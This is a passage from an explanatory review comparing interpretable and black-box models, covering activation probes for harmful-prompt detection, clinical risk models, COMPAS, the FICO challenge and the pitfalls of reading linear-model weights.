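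| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | +0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | +1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | +1.24 |

The largest gap is 1.35 points, or a few dozen test prompts. Oldfield and colleagues tried only two layers per model in this comparison. When they tried six layers of Llama 3.2 3B, both probes had their best validation score at layer 12, where the test gap was 0.16 points. Choosing a better layer improved the linear probe more than raising the polynomial's degree by four had. Gaps on particular topics can be larger than the average gap. With Gemma, the polynomial was almost ten points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about private information and on those about social stereotypes.

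Anyone can calculate exactly how much each pair of activations contributed to the polynomial's score, but there are over 14 million pairs, and Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that people can't easily make sense of the combinations. For a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the degree-2 score was 18.11, and the most influential pairs contributed 0.005 each.

### Data unlike the training set

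Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix, using Gemma 3 27B, and found that flexible probes did better than simpler ones on other datasets, even though a flexible probe might be expected to fit quirks of its training data.

| Test data | Measure | Linear | Small neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | F1 | 46.3 | 53.0 | 57.7 |
| ToxicChat | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 12.5% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
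| OpenAI moderation set | F1 | 66.3 | 67.4 | 69.0 |
| HarmBench | Harmful prompts caught | 99.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

On ToxicChat, the gap between the linear and polynomial probes is 11.4 points, much larger than on WildGuardMix. A different threshold wouldn't remove this gap, because the polynomial probe caught more of the toxic prompts (82.2% against 78.7%) while wrongly flagging fewer harmless ones. Raising the linear probe's threshold to reduce its false alarms could only make it miss more toxic prompts.

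All three probes have low F1 scores on ToxicChat, partly because only about 7% of its prompts are toxic and its labels follow different rules. For example, a request for bikini wallpapers is labeled harmless in ToxicChat, but the nonlinear probes flagged it. The polynomial's lead on this set could therefore reflect a closer match to ToxicChat's rules as well as better detection of harm. The result comes from only one layer of one language model.

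A much more flexible detector can transfer to a new language model. In *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, ffabffrasca describes ACT-ViT, which detects false statements from activations using a vision transformer, a network designed for images. The researchers kept the trained transformer fixed and fitted only a linear adapter for the new language model. The adapted detector clearly outperformed an ordinary probe.

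Readable features don't guarantee good results on new data either. Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoder probes on eight data sets with altered test texts, such as translations or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The probes often did worse than logistic regression. One autoencoder entry, which seemed to stand for "living room", detected the phrase with an AUC of at least 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French translations, so its apparent meaning was correct only for English. The experiment didn't include kernel probes or neural networks, so it isn't evidence for or against the polynomial's advantage on ToxicChat.

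### Whether the number of features explains the small gaps

Kantamneni and colleagues' results fit the theory that a straight boundary is enough when features outnumber examples. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 activations per token, while each probe had at most 1,024 training examples. By Cover's count, a linear probe can usually fit that few examples perfectly, as with the leukaemia data, so a curved boundary usually can't reduce the training error further.

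The same count can't explain the small gaps on WildGuardMix. After setting aside a fifth of the training prompts for validation, Oldfield and colleagues had about 69,000 left, or 13 for each weight of Gemma's linear probe. That is far above the capacity of two prompts per weight, so the probe could not have fit arbitrary labels. Yet it reached an F1 score of 97.8% on the validation prompts, so the harmful and harmless prompts were already almost linearly separable.

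Kernel probes probably gain little over linear probes because the language model has already computed nonlinear features of its input. A kernel classifier is linear in a larger set of derived features, and a linear probe is linear in features that the network has learned. The results for Llama 3.2 3B support this explanation. The polynomial probe's advantage over the linear probe grew from 0.16 points at layer 12 to 1.30 at layer 16, although both layers have the same number of activations and the probes used the same prompts. Differences this small could be partly chance, but if they are real, they must come from how each layer represents the concept.

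## Evidence from medicine, criminal justice and credit

Hospitals, courts and banks usually have a few dozen features that people recorded by hand, such as age, previous arrests or missed payments, whereas a probe works with thousands of features that a language model has already computed. Errors in medicine, criminal justice and credit can harm people's health, take away their freedom or deny them a loan, and Rudin's argument for interpretable models is about such decisions.

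### Logistic regression in clinical studies

Doctors use risk models, usually logistic regression, to estimate outcomes such as a patient's chance of dying within a month. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, looked for studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning, which they defined to include decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. They kept 71 of 927 articles published between January 2016 and August 2017. The studies had a median of 1,250 patients and 19 candidate features.

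These studies contained 282 comparisons with usable AUCs. Because an AUC can't exceed 1, the reviewers compared its logit, ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)), which has no upper limit. They also checked each comparison for five possible sources of bias. One was a faulty or unclear test procedure. The other four were differences in how the researchers treated the two kinds of model: whether they selected features beforehand, how they handled continuous measurements, which features they considered, and whether they corrected for rare outcomes. The reviewers rated a comparison as having a high risk of bias if they found even one problem or unclear answer.

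The last column below converts the average difference into the AUC that machine learning would reach if logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75.

| Risk of bias | Comparisons | Advantage of machine learning, in logit(AUC) | 95% interval | Equivalent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 145 | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 | 0.75 |
| High | 137 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0.81 |
| All | 282 | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 | 0.79 |

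Machine learning's average advantage came entirely from comparisons that may have been flawed. A common flaw was to tune a model or select its features on all the data, including the test cases. This probably helps flexible methods most, because they have more settings to tune.

The finding is less conclusive than the review's title suggests. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, the low-risk interval is consistent with an average machine learning AUC between 0.71 and 0.78. That average covers every machine learning method, including single decision trees, which were the most common and performed worst, so it can hide an accuracy gap between the best models of each kind. But the studies may also have underestimated logistic regression, because only seven of the 71 examined whether a feature's effect was nonlinear.

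Many clinical studies are also too small to detect a realistic difference between models. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, a study of 78 patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.881 and the best ensemble had 0.885. The study could reliably detect only AUC differences of about 0.031 or more, which is twice the spread between its best and worst classifiers.

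Linear models can match more complex models even in large samples. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models on data from about 63,000 elderly patients with several long-term conditions. A logistic regression with a penalty that removes weak features had the highest AUC, 0.733, ahead of a random forest and a neural network.

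### Data quality and model type

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that researchers would gain more from better data than from more complex models. They attribute the small gaps between machine learning and logistic regression to the data, since clinical tables tend to be small and noisy, with few features and a yes-or-no outcome. Theory also predicts little benefit from a flexible model under these conditions.

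Hu and colleagues cite a study in which a random forest could need more than 20 times as many events per feature as logistic regression to perform stably. An event is a patient who has the outcome, such as a death. By a common rule of thumb, logistic regression needs ten events per feature. With 20 features and an event rate of 18%, the median in Christodoulou and colleagues' review, that means about 1,100 patients. A random forest could need about 22,000, far more than the typical study has.

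Their viewpoint doesn't include an experiment that improves the data and the model separately, so it can't show which matters more. Better data might also widen the accuracy gap between flexible and interpretable models. Flexible models usually gain most from larger samples, cleaner labels and more features, so a hospital that followed this advice could end up with a stronger reason to use a black box.

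### Newer reviews that favour machine learning

Some later reviews do find an advantage for flexible models. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches*, pooled 12 studies on predicting obstructed coronary arteries, with 89,143 patients. Machine learning had an AUC 0.09 higher than the traditional approach (interval 0.05 to 0.13).

However, the traditional approaches were mostly established scores, such as the Framingham Risk Score, and in one study they were human experts. In two of the 12 studies, the model that Guo and colleagues counted as machine learning was a logistic regression. A new model, whether linear or nonlinear, benefits from weights fitted to similar patients and often from extra features. The difference of 0.09 therefore doesn't measure the benefit of using a black-box model.

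*Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores* (Yu, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference for heart attack patients who had a procedure to reopen a coronary artery. Machine learning models predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for conventional scores. Six of the ten studies included logistic regression among the machine learning models. It was the only machine learning model in one study and the best in another.

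Reviews that use regression or other statistical methods as the baseline find a smaller advantage for machine learning. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention* covers deaths after a coronary procedure. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* covers a complication of stomach cancer surgery, and *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* covers obesity. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers models that predict which stroke patients will remain disabled after doctors reopen a blocked artery.

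| Outcome | Machine learning AUC | Traditional AUC | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after coronary procedure | 0.89 | 0.86 | p = 0.54 |
| Leak after stomach cancer surgery | 0.85 | 0.78 | p = 0.09, with only two machine learning studies |
| Obesity | 0.76 | 0.75 | no significant difference |
| Disability after stroke treatment | 0.81 | 0.83 | simple averages of 18 and four models |

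The stroke review also shows that the way a linear model is trained can greatly affect its accuracy. In one of its studies, ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.56 on test patients, barely better than guessing. A regularised version reached 0.90, slightly above a support vector machine (0.89) and a random forest (0.87). Testing only the ordinary version would have suggested a large gap between linear and kernel models. The study had only 115 patients, so the order of the top three means little.

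Flexible models can also perform better on training data than on new data. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of patients who had survived a heart attack. Random forests scored highest on training data, at 0.87 on a measure equivalent to AUC, but scored 0.10 lower on validation data. Logistic regression scored 0.80 on both.

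### Whether the predicted risks are right

AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but doctors also need accurate risk estimates. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the event. Christodoulou and colleagues found that 79% of the studies they reviewed didn't discuss calibration.

Measuring calibration on real patients is difficult because nobody knows their true risks. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, therefore simulated patients with known risks. The 48 main scenarios combined four relationships between features and risk (linear, smoothly curved, with interactions, and with an asymmetric curve), three event rates and four sample sizes. He compared three tabular foundation models with a penalised logistic regression that matches the average predicted risk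 to the observed event rate.

TabPFN-3.5 had a calibration error equivalent to logistic regression's in 44 scenarios and a lower one in four others. Those four each had only 200 patients and a 3% event rate, so logistic regression had about six events to learn from. In 1,000 further random designs, the foundation models were better by more than the chosen margin in 25% to 38% and worse by that margin in none.

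These results slightly favour the foundation models, but Ebrahim's margins were so wide that even a perfect model counted as equivalent to logistic regression in 12 of the 48 scenarios. Good calibration also doesn't imply good ranking. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a doctor decide whom to treat first. The experiment therefore shows that a linear model can give risks about as trustworthy as a foundation model's, but not that the linear model distinguishes patients as well.

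### Asthma and the pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, partly to help decide whom to admit to hospital. In a summary of the project, Verma and Gill report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. This large gap made the neural network the obvious choice on test performance alone.

In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana, who trained the neural network, describes another model trained on the same data, which consisted of readable rules. It was less accurate than the network, but one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. When the researchers asked about this rule, the doctors said the pattern was probably real, because they considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia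 patients that they probably admitted those patients at once, often to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

Treatment can reverse the pattern, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that with ordinary care, 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die, and 12% of the others. Doctors give the asthma patients intensive care, which cuts their death rate to 8%. The records then show a death rate of 8% for patients with asthma and 12% for those without, so a model correctly learns that asthma predicts survival. If a hospital used this model to send low-risk patients home, asthma patients would lose the treatment that made them low-risk, and their death rate would rise towards 20%.

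Testing on held-out patients can't detect this error because those patients received the same treatment as the training patients, so the asthma rule improves the predictions for them too. Removing the rule would probably lower the AUC but make the model safer. The 0.09 difference in AUC between the neural network and logistic regression therefore reflects how well each predicted deaths under existing care, but the hospital needed to know who would die without that care.

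Whether a model is suitable depends on its purpose. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers a later pneumonia model suitable for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients as doctors now treat them. He argues that the model needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway also appear to lower the risk, and some curves jump at round-number ages, which he attributes more to human decisions and policies than to biology.

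The original project's team rejected the neural network in favour of logistic regression, whose weight on asthma they could change by hand. The network had probably learned the same asthma pattern. The team could have tried to remove it, but Caruana worried that the network had also learned other dangerous patterns that the rules had not revealed.

Changing a weight by hand has limits. The records contain little information about how asthma patients fare without intensive care, and Caruana notes that collecting it would be unethical, so the new weight depends on medical judgment. People can also correct only the patterns that surprise them, so a misleading pattern that fits a doctor's expectations could stay in the model.

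In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) returned to the pneumonia problem with additive models that included terms for pairs of variables, an early form of the explainable boosting machine. They accept that readable models such as logistic regression are often much less accurate. Their additive model, however, had an AUC of about 0.86, compared with 0.85 for random forests and 0.84 for logistic regression. On these results, the hospital could have used a model that doctors could inspect without losing any accuracy. Logistic regression was also close behind, which suggests that the large gap of the 1990s depended partly on how researchers had prepared the data or trained the models.

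### COMPAS and the prediction of reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial scoring system that American courts and parole boards use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. Its calculation is secret and uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model made by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest sum of training error and a fixed penalty per rule. On data from Broward County, Florida, it took under a minute to find the best list and prove that no other list scored better:

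1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar true and false positive rates in Broward County. The list has an obvious defect, because its prediction for a man with no prior offences changes from arrest to no arrest on his 21st birthday. The rules also treat young men and young women differently, which a court might not allow. A defendant could challenge either point, which would be much harder if the score were secret.

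In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with linear and kernel classifiers on data from the same county. Their smallest model was a logistic regression on age and number of previous convictions.

| Model | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2 | 66.8% |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 66.6% |
| COMPAS | up to 137 | 65.4% |
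| RBF support vector machine | 7 | 65.2% |

The seven-feature rows compare a straight boundary directly with a curved one, and the curved one was 1.4 points less accurate. Five extra features didn't help logistic regression either. All the models were poor predictors. About 45% of the defendants reoffended, so a rule that predicted no reoffending for everyone would have been right about 55% of the time. Semenova and colleagues' work on noise suggests that a complex model has few real patterns to learn when the features contain so little information about the outcome.

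The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about complexity. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys instead of training it with a standard machine learning algorithm. It is a black box because it is secret, and according to Rudin, its documentation indicates that it would be interpretable if the company published it. Its results suggest that keeping the model secret and using 130 factors did not make it more accurate, but they don't show how accurate a state-of-the-art black box would be. Rudin cites two wider studies in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods were about equally accurate across several types of crime and definitions of reoffending.

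A long list of inputs is also more likely to contain a mistake, because people enter the factors by hand. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of surveys with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of those with three entries. In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin gives the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. These percentages don't measure how often errors lead to wrong decisions. One wrong answer among 130 may hardly change a score, whereas a wrong number of prior offences can reverse the CORELS prediction.

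Judges also need to know which facts a score leaves out. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. A judge who assumes that the score already accounts for seriousness may give it too little weight. The CORELS list would help a judge avoid this mistake because its four lines show every factor it uses.

### The FICO credit challenge

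In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition on explaining machine learning models. The company provided data on about 10,000 loan applicants, with 23 features for each, such as the number of recent credit inquiries and the share of available credit in use. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it.

Rudin's team at Duke University instead submitted an interpretable model, an additive model with two layers. The first layer computes a partial risk score for each of ten subscales, and the second combines these scores into a final risk. A reader can therefore trace a high risk to a subscale and then to the features within it.

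| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Duke, two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Best black-box result on each measure | 73% | 0.80 |
| IBM, six questions | 71.8% | 0.62 |

Among the black boxes, boosted decision trees had the highest accuracy and a two-layer neural network had the highest AUC. The Duke model's lead is too small to show that it was better. Even if the team had tested it on all 10,000 applicants, its accuracy would still have had a standard error of about 0.4 points. But the results make it unlikely that the black boxes are much more accurate.

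IBM's model won first prize, and the Duke team received a separate recognition prize. IBM's model is easier to read than Duke's, but it was 2.0 points less accurate and much worse at ranking applicants. These two readable models therefore differed in a way that traded accuracy for readability, but there was no such trade-off between the Duke model and the black boxes.

One of the 23 features, External Risk Estimate, appears from its name to be a risk score from another model. If so, Duke's subscales show how much that score contributed but not why it was high, so some of the complexity is in that other model. A strong summary score among the inputs would also help any simple model do well.

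The tie in 2018 may not hold for newer models. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), gradient boosting was the strongest conventional method, but the foundation model TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default data sets. This agrees with the TabArena results, where additive models performed about as well as tree ensembles but worse than foundation models. A small improvement can matter to a large lender, since a gain of half a percentage point in accuracy across a million applicants a year means 5,000 more correct decisions.

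### Rudin's argument in full

Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, but she denies only that it is *necessary*. Her claim about typical performance is limited to structured data with naturally meaningful features, where she argues that neural networks and tree ensembles often do no better than logistic regression or rule lists once an analyst has prepared the features well. She attributes this to the Rashomon effect.

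She also explains why published comparisons might exaggerate the gap. Journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have an incentive to leave out strong baselines, choose favourable data sets, and tune their own method more carefully than competing methods. Christodoulou and colleagues' review supports this suspicion, since machine learning's advantage disappeared in the comparisons with a low risk of bias.

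Her most original point is that benchmarks compare algorithms on a fixed data set, whereas an analyst on a real project can study a model, notice something odd, correct the data and train again. If a readable model makes errors in the data easier to find, its interpretability can improve accuracy, even beyond that of a black box that was slightly more accurate at first.

Rudin's main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements, corrected problems in the data set and exposed false assumptions about how the data was generated. The team's most accurate models were sparse and used meaningful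 features.

Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, a government could forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She also argues that explanations fitted to a black box afterwards cannot replace an interpretable model, because they can misdescribe what the black box computes.

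### How the argument fares

The Florida and FICO results support the claim that a trade-off isn't necessary, because in both cases a readable model matched the more complex models on the same data. They can't support the claim about repair, because nobody corrected the data between rounds of training. The pneumonia case is a better test of that claim. There, a readable model exposed a dangerous flaw that didn't show in the accuracy figures. But the researchers didn't measure whether the repaired model saved more patients, and it would probably have scored lower on the old test data.

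The grid project comes closest to showing a rise in accuracy, but it doesn't separate the effect of the readable models from the effect of experts spending a long time on messy data. A fairer test would give two similar teams the same raw data, let only one use readable models while cleaning it, and compare the final predictions.

An analyst could use a readable model to find and correct errors, then deploy a black box trained on the corrected data, so the argument about repair also doesn't settle which model to deploy. Rudin allows the opposite combination, with a black box as a baseline during development and a readable model for the decisions. In the pneumonia case, correcting the data wouldn't have been enough, because the asthma records were accurate but were used to answer a different question. A black box trained on the same records would have kept the pattern.

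Researchers can also find such flaws in black-box models. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that researchers found had learned to use the word "portable", printed on images from a particular type of machine. Radhakrishnan and colleagues similarly found that their lipstick detector relied on the eyes. Rudin argues that an interpretable model would have made the X-ray flaw impossible to miss. Reading a model probably does make such flaws easier to find, and more reliably so, though none of these cases measures by how much.

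Rudin acknowledges that a short list of weighted pixels explains nothing, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own, and that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy on images. She suggests neural networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a known bird species, and reports that these are about as accurate as the networks they derive from. A reader can see which parts matched, but a neural network still computes the similarity, as in KernelICL. Rudin also acknowledges that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that many organisations don't have analysts with the right training. She accepts that some high-stakes problem might require a black box, but writes that she hasn't encountered one.

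The disagreement comes partly from her definition of interpretability, which she wants each field to set for itself. This is sensible in practice, since a radiologist and a loan officer need different things from a model, but it also makes her general claim hard to refute. If a linear model falls short, she can substitute an additive model, and if that falls short, a network that compares image parts. Caruana and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the trade-off partly because they took readable models to mean logistic regression and single trees.

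Other critics question how much interpretability matters. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine often relies on treatments nobody fully understands, and that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying that a method works can be more important than explaining how. In the asthma case, however, a high AUC on past patients was no evidence that the model would make good admission decisions. A trial that randomly assigned hospitals to use the model or not could provide that evidence, and could do so equally well for a black box, but it would expose patients to any flaw that a doctor might have caught by reading the model first.

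### Which models people used

Accuracy doesn't seem to have determined which of these models were used. The pneumonia team used logistic regression instead of its most accurate model. COMPAS was already widely used, though it is no more accurate than a short list of rules. Rudin writes that the justice system kept moving towards proprietary models despite evidence of equal accuracy. She blames the business model, since a company can charge for each COMPAS score but could hardly charge for a list of rules that a judge could memorise.

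Rudin's article and slides don't mention any court that adopted the CORELS list or any lender that adopted the Duke model. The Duke team put its model on a public website, where visitors could explore it. This shows that the model is readable, but a competition doesn't test a model under the changing applicants, legal checks and software constraints of a working bank.

Doctors have developed hundreds of simple scores by hand, and algorithms can now help. Rudin describes a collaborator who had spent months adding, removing and rounding the items of a score. He then used RiskSLIM, an algorithm that finds small whole-number weights, in work on a World Health Organization screening scale for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults.

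In the reviews by Guo and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, machine learning models outperformed the scores already in use by about 0.09 AUC. Since some of the winning models were logistic regressions, a hospital with an outdated score could first refit a linear or additive model to its own recent patients. It would then know how much of the improvement required a black box.

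## What the weights of a simple model do and do not show

The pneumonia team preferred logistic regression because it could see and change the weight on asthma. The weight on a feature is the change in the score when that feature rises by one unit and every other feature stays the same. The weight alone does not show that the feature is related to the outcome, that a feature with a larger weight is more important, or that changing the feature would change the outcome, though people often infer such things from it.

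### Suppressor variables

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two brain sensors. Let the label s be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let d be unrelated noise with mean 0 and variance 1, such as interference from the heartbeat. One sensor picks up the signal and the noise, and the other picks up only the noise:

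x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The rule x₁ − x₂ recovers the label perfectly. Its weights, (1, −1), make the two sensors look equally important, although x₂ alone predicts the label no better than chance. For example, if s = +1 and d = −1.5, then x₁ is −0.5, which gives the wrong class. Subtracting x₂ = −1.5 gives the correct label, +1.

A feature like x₂ is a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the label, but the model can use it to remove noise from a feature that is related. If d follows a bell curve, a model using x₁ alone classifies 84% of cases correctly, and adding x₂ raises this to 100%, so the weight on x₂ is not a training error.

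Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a medical case in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. To use invented numbers, suppose normal blood pressure averages 120 at age 40 and 135 at age 70, and the disease depends on how far a patient is above the average for their age. A reading of 135 is then a warning sign at 40 but normal at 70. A linear model can allow for this by subtracting half a point of blood pressure for each year of age, which gives age a negative weight. Someone who saw that weight could easily conclude, wrongly, that growing older protects against the disease.

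The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. If a hiring model has a non-zero weight on sex, a regulator can't tell from the weight whether the model uses sex to predict job performance or to cancel an irrelevant difference between men and women in another feature, such as a test score.

A suppressor doesn't always get a large weight. If x₂ also had its own measurement noise, with a variance of 4, the best weight on it would be only a fifth as large as the weight on x₁.

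### The Haufe correction

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern. They multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, and divide by the variance of the score. In the sensor example, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. With rows separated by a semicolon, the calculation is

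[2, 1; 1, 1] × (1, −1) = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0)

The score has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), and x₂ drops out.

| Vector | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, −1) | How should a model combine the features to recover the label? |
| Pattern | (1, 0) | How much does each feature change, on average, when the score rises by 1? |

A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient has to decode the signal accurately, which requires the weights. The pattern can't replace them in prediction, since a rule that used only x₁ would be wrong 16% of the time. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, however, because a large weight can fall on tissue unrelated to the function the surgeon wants to protect.

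Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated data sets with 64 sensors each. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. Penalizing the absolute size of the weights raised this to 0.65, and penalizing their squares raised it to 0.76. The corrected patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. Interference made up 60% of the simulated data, so weights may be less misleading where interference is weaker.

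They found a similar contrast in real recordings of a resting person's brain rhythms, which they separated into components with another linear method. Each of the five patterns they examined almost perfectly matched what a single source inside the brain would produce, with correlations of at least 0.96. For the corresponding weights, the highest correlation was 0.56.

The corrected pattern describes the data more than it describes the classifier. With ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the label, which a researcher can calculate without training a model. In the simulation, this covariance was about as close to the truth as the corrected patterns were.

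The correction also works for kernel models, since one can calculate the covariance between a feature and any model's output, so a linear model has no advantage here. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to kernel ridge regression, which predicts numbers. But the pattern captures only linear relationships. In the exclusive-or problem, both features have entries of zero, although together they determine the label. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the size of each entry, because the sign can still depend on the training penalty and on correlations between sources.

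Popular methods for explaining black boxes have the same problem with suppressors. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature among the cases and measures how much accuracy falls. Shuffling x₂ in the sensor example lowers accuracy from 100% to 76%, so x₂ appears important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms mathematically that this method assigns importance to suppressors, whereas the pattern does not.

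*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls the supposed trade-off between prediction and interpretability misleading. Both conclusions are right when a model is used to learn which features are related to the outcome. But a lender who wants to know how a model computed one applicant's score can read each feature's exact contribution from a linear model, which has no equivalent in an RBF machine.

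### Correlated features

A model can also divide weight between correlated features in different ways. Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, from tax returns and from payslips, and the two figures always agree. If the correct weight on income is 0.04, any two weights that add up to 0.04 give identical scores, such as (0.04, 0), (0.02, 0.02) or (0.10, −0.06). A penalty on squared weights selects the equal split, which makes each record look half as important as income really is. With the weights (0.10, −0.06), a higher income on the payslips would appear to count against the applicant.

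When two features are strongly correlated, a linear model trained on a new sample could have quite different weights and almost the same accuracy. For example, if two standardised features have a correlation of 0.95, least squares estimates the sum of their weights about six times as precisely as the difference between them. The predictions depend mainly on the sum, because the features usually rise and fall together.

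The sign of a weight can also depend on which other features the modeller includes. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model accounts for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of elderly and younger people:

| Group | Share vaccinated | Flu risk if vaccinated | Flu risk if unvaccinated |
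|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Younger | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| Everyone | 45% | 9.1% | 6.9% |

The vaccine halves the risk of flu in both age groups, but vaccinated people catch flu more often overall than unvaccinated people because most of them are elderly. The weight on vaccination is therefore positive in a model that leaves out age and negative in one that includes it.

The Haufe correction would be a worse guide than the weight for someone deciding whether to get vaccinated. It relates each feature to the score separately, so it would link vaccination to a higher risk even when the model's weight was correctly negative. The pattern is the better guide in the sensor example, so choosing between the pattern and the weight requires knowledge of how the data arose, which the trained model doesn't contain.

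Even a stable weight with the expected sign may not show how changing a feature would affect the outcome. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to credit scores, by asking for a higher credit limit. Someone who owes 3,000 on a limit of 10,000 uses 30% of their credit, and raising the limit to 15,000 cuts this to 20%. This improves the score without making the borrower any more able to repay.

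### Units, long lists and engineered features

A weight's size depends on the feature's units, so a reader can't compare raw weights. In the loan model, the weight on missed payments is 20 times as large as the weight on income in thousands. But if incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000 and missed payments have one of 0.5, a typical difference in income changes the score by 0.8 and a typical difference in missed payments changes it by only 0.4. A feature's importance measured this way depends on the population as well as the model, so a lender whose applicants all had similar incomes would get the opposite ranking from the same weights.

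In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the best linear classifier gives an uninformative feature twice the weight of an informative one. The units also exaggerate this weight, because the uninformative feature varies much less. When both features are standardised, its weight is less than half that of the informative feature, though still far from zero.

When a model has thousands of features, readers usually look only at the largest weights, which may not explain a given prediction. Suppose a text contains one word with a weight of +1 and 150 words with weights of −0.01. The small weights add up to −1.5 and determine the class, but none of them would appear in a list of the ten largest.

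Lipton argues that even linear models with few weights often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can use raw or lightly processed inputs. For example, a network might take a patient's hourly heart rates, while a linear model might need the slope of the heart rate over six hours multiplied by the share of missing readings. He cites his own work on clinical records, in which linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks only by giving up easily understood features. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) repeats the argument and adds that features built for one task are less likely to be useful for another.

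This argument shows that a linear model isn't more interpretable than the network in every respect, but it doesn't show that the network is readable. A person who understands every heart rate in the input still can't follow what the network does with them. The argument matters less when the engineered features are familiar, as body mass index is to any doctor, and more when they aren't. An RBF machine is an extreme case, because it is a linear model on infinitely many engineered features.

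### Unstable curves in additive models

Correlated features make the curves of additive models ambiguous too. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) distinguishes a serious form of this ambiguity from a harmless one, in which a modeller can raise one curve by a constant and lower another by the same amount without changing any prediction. Centring every curve on zero removes the harmless form.

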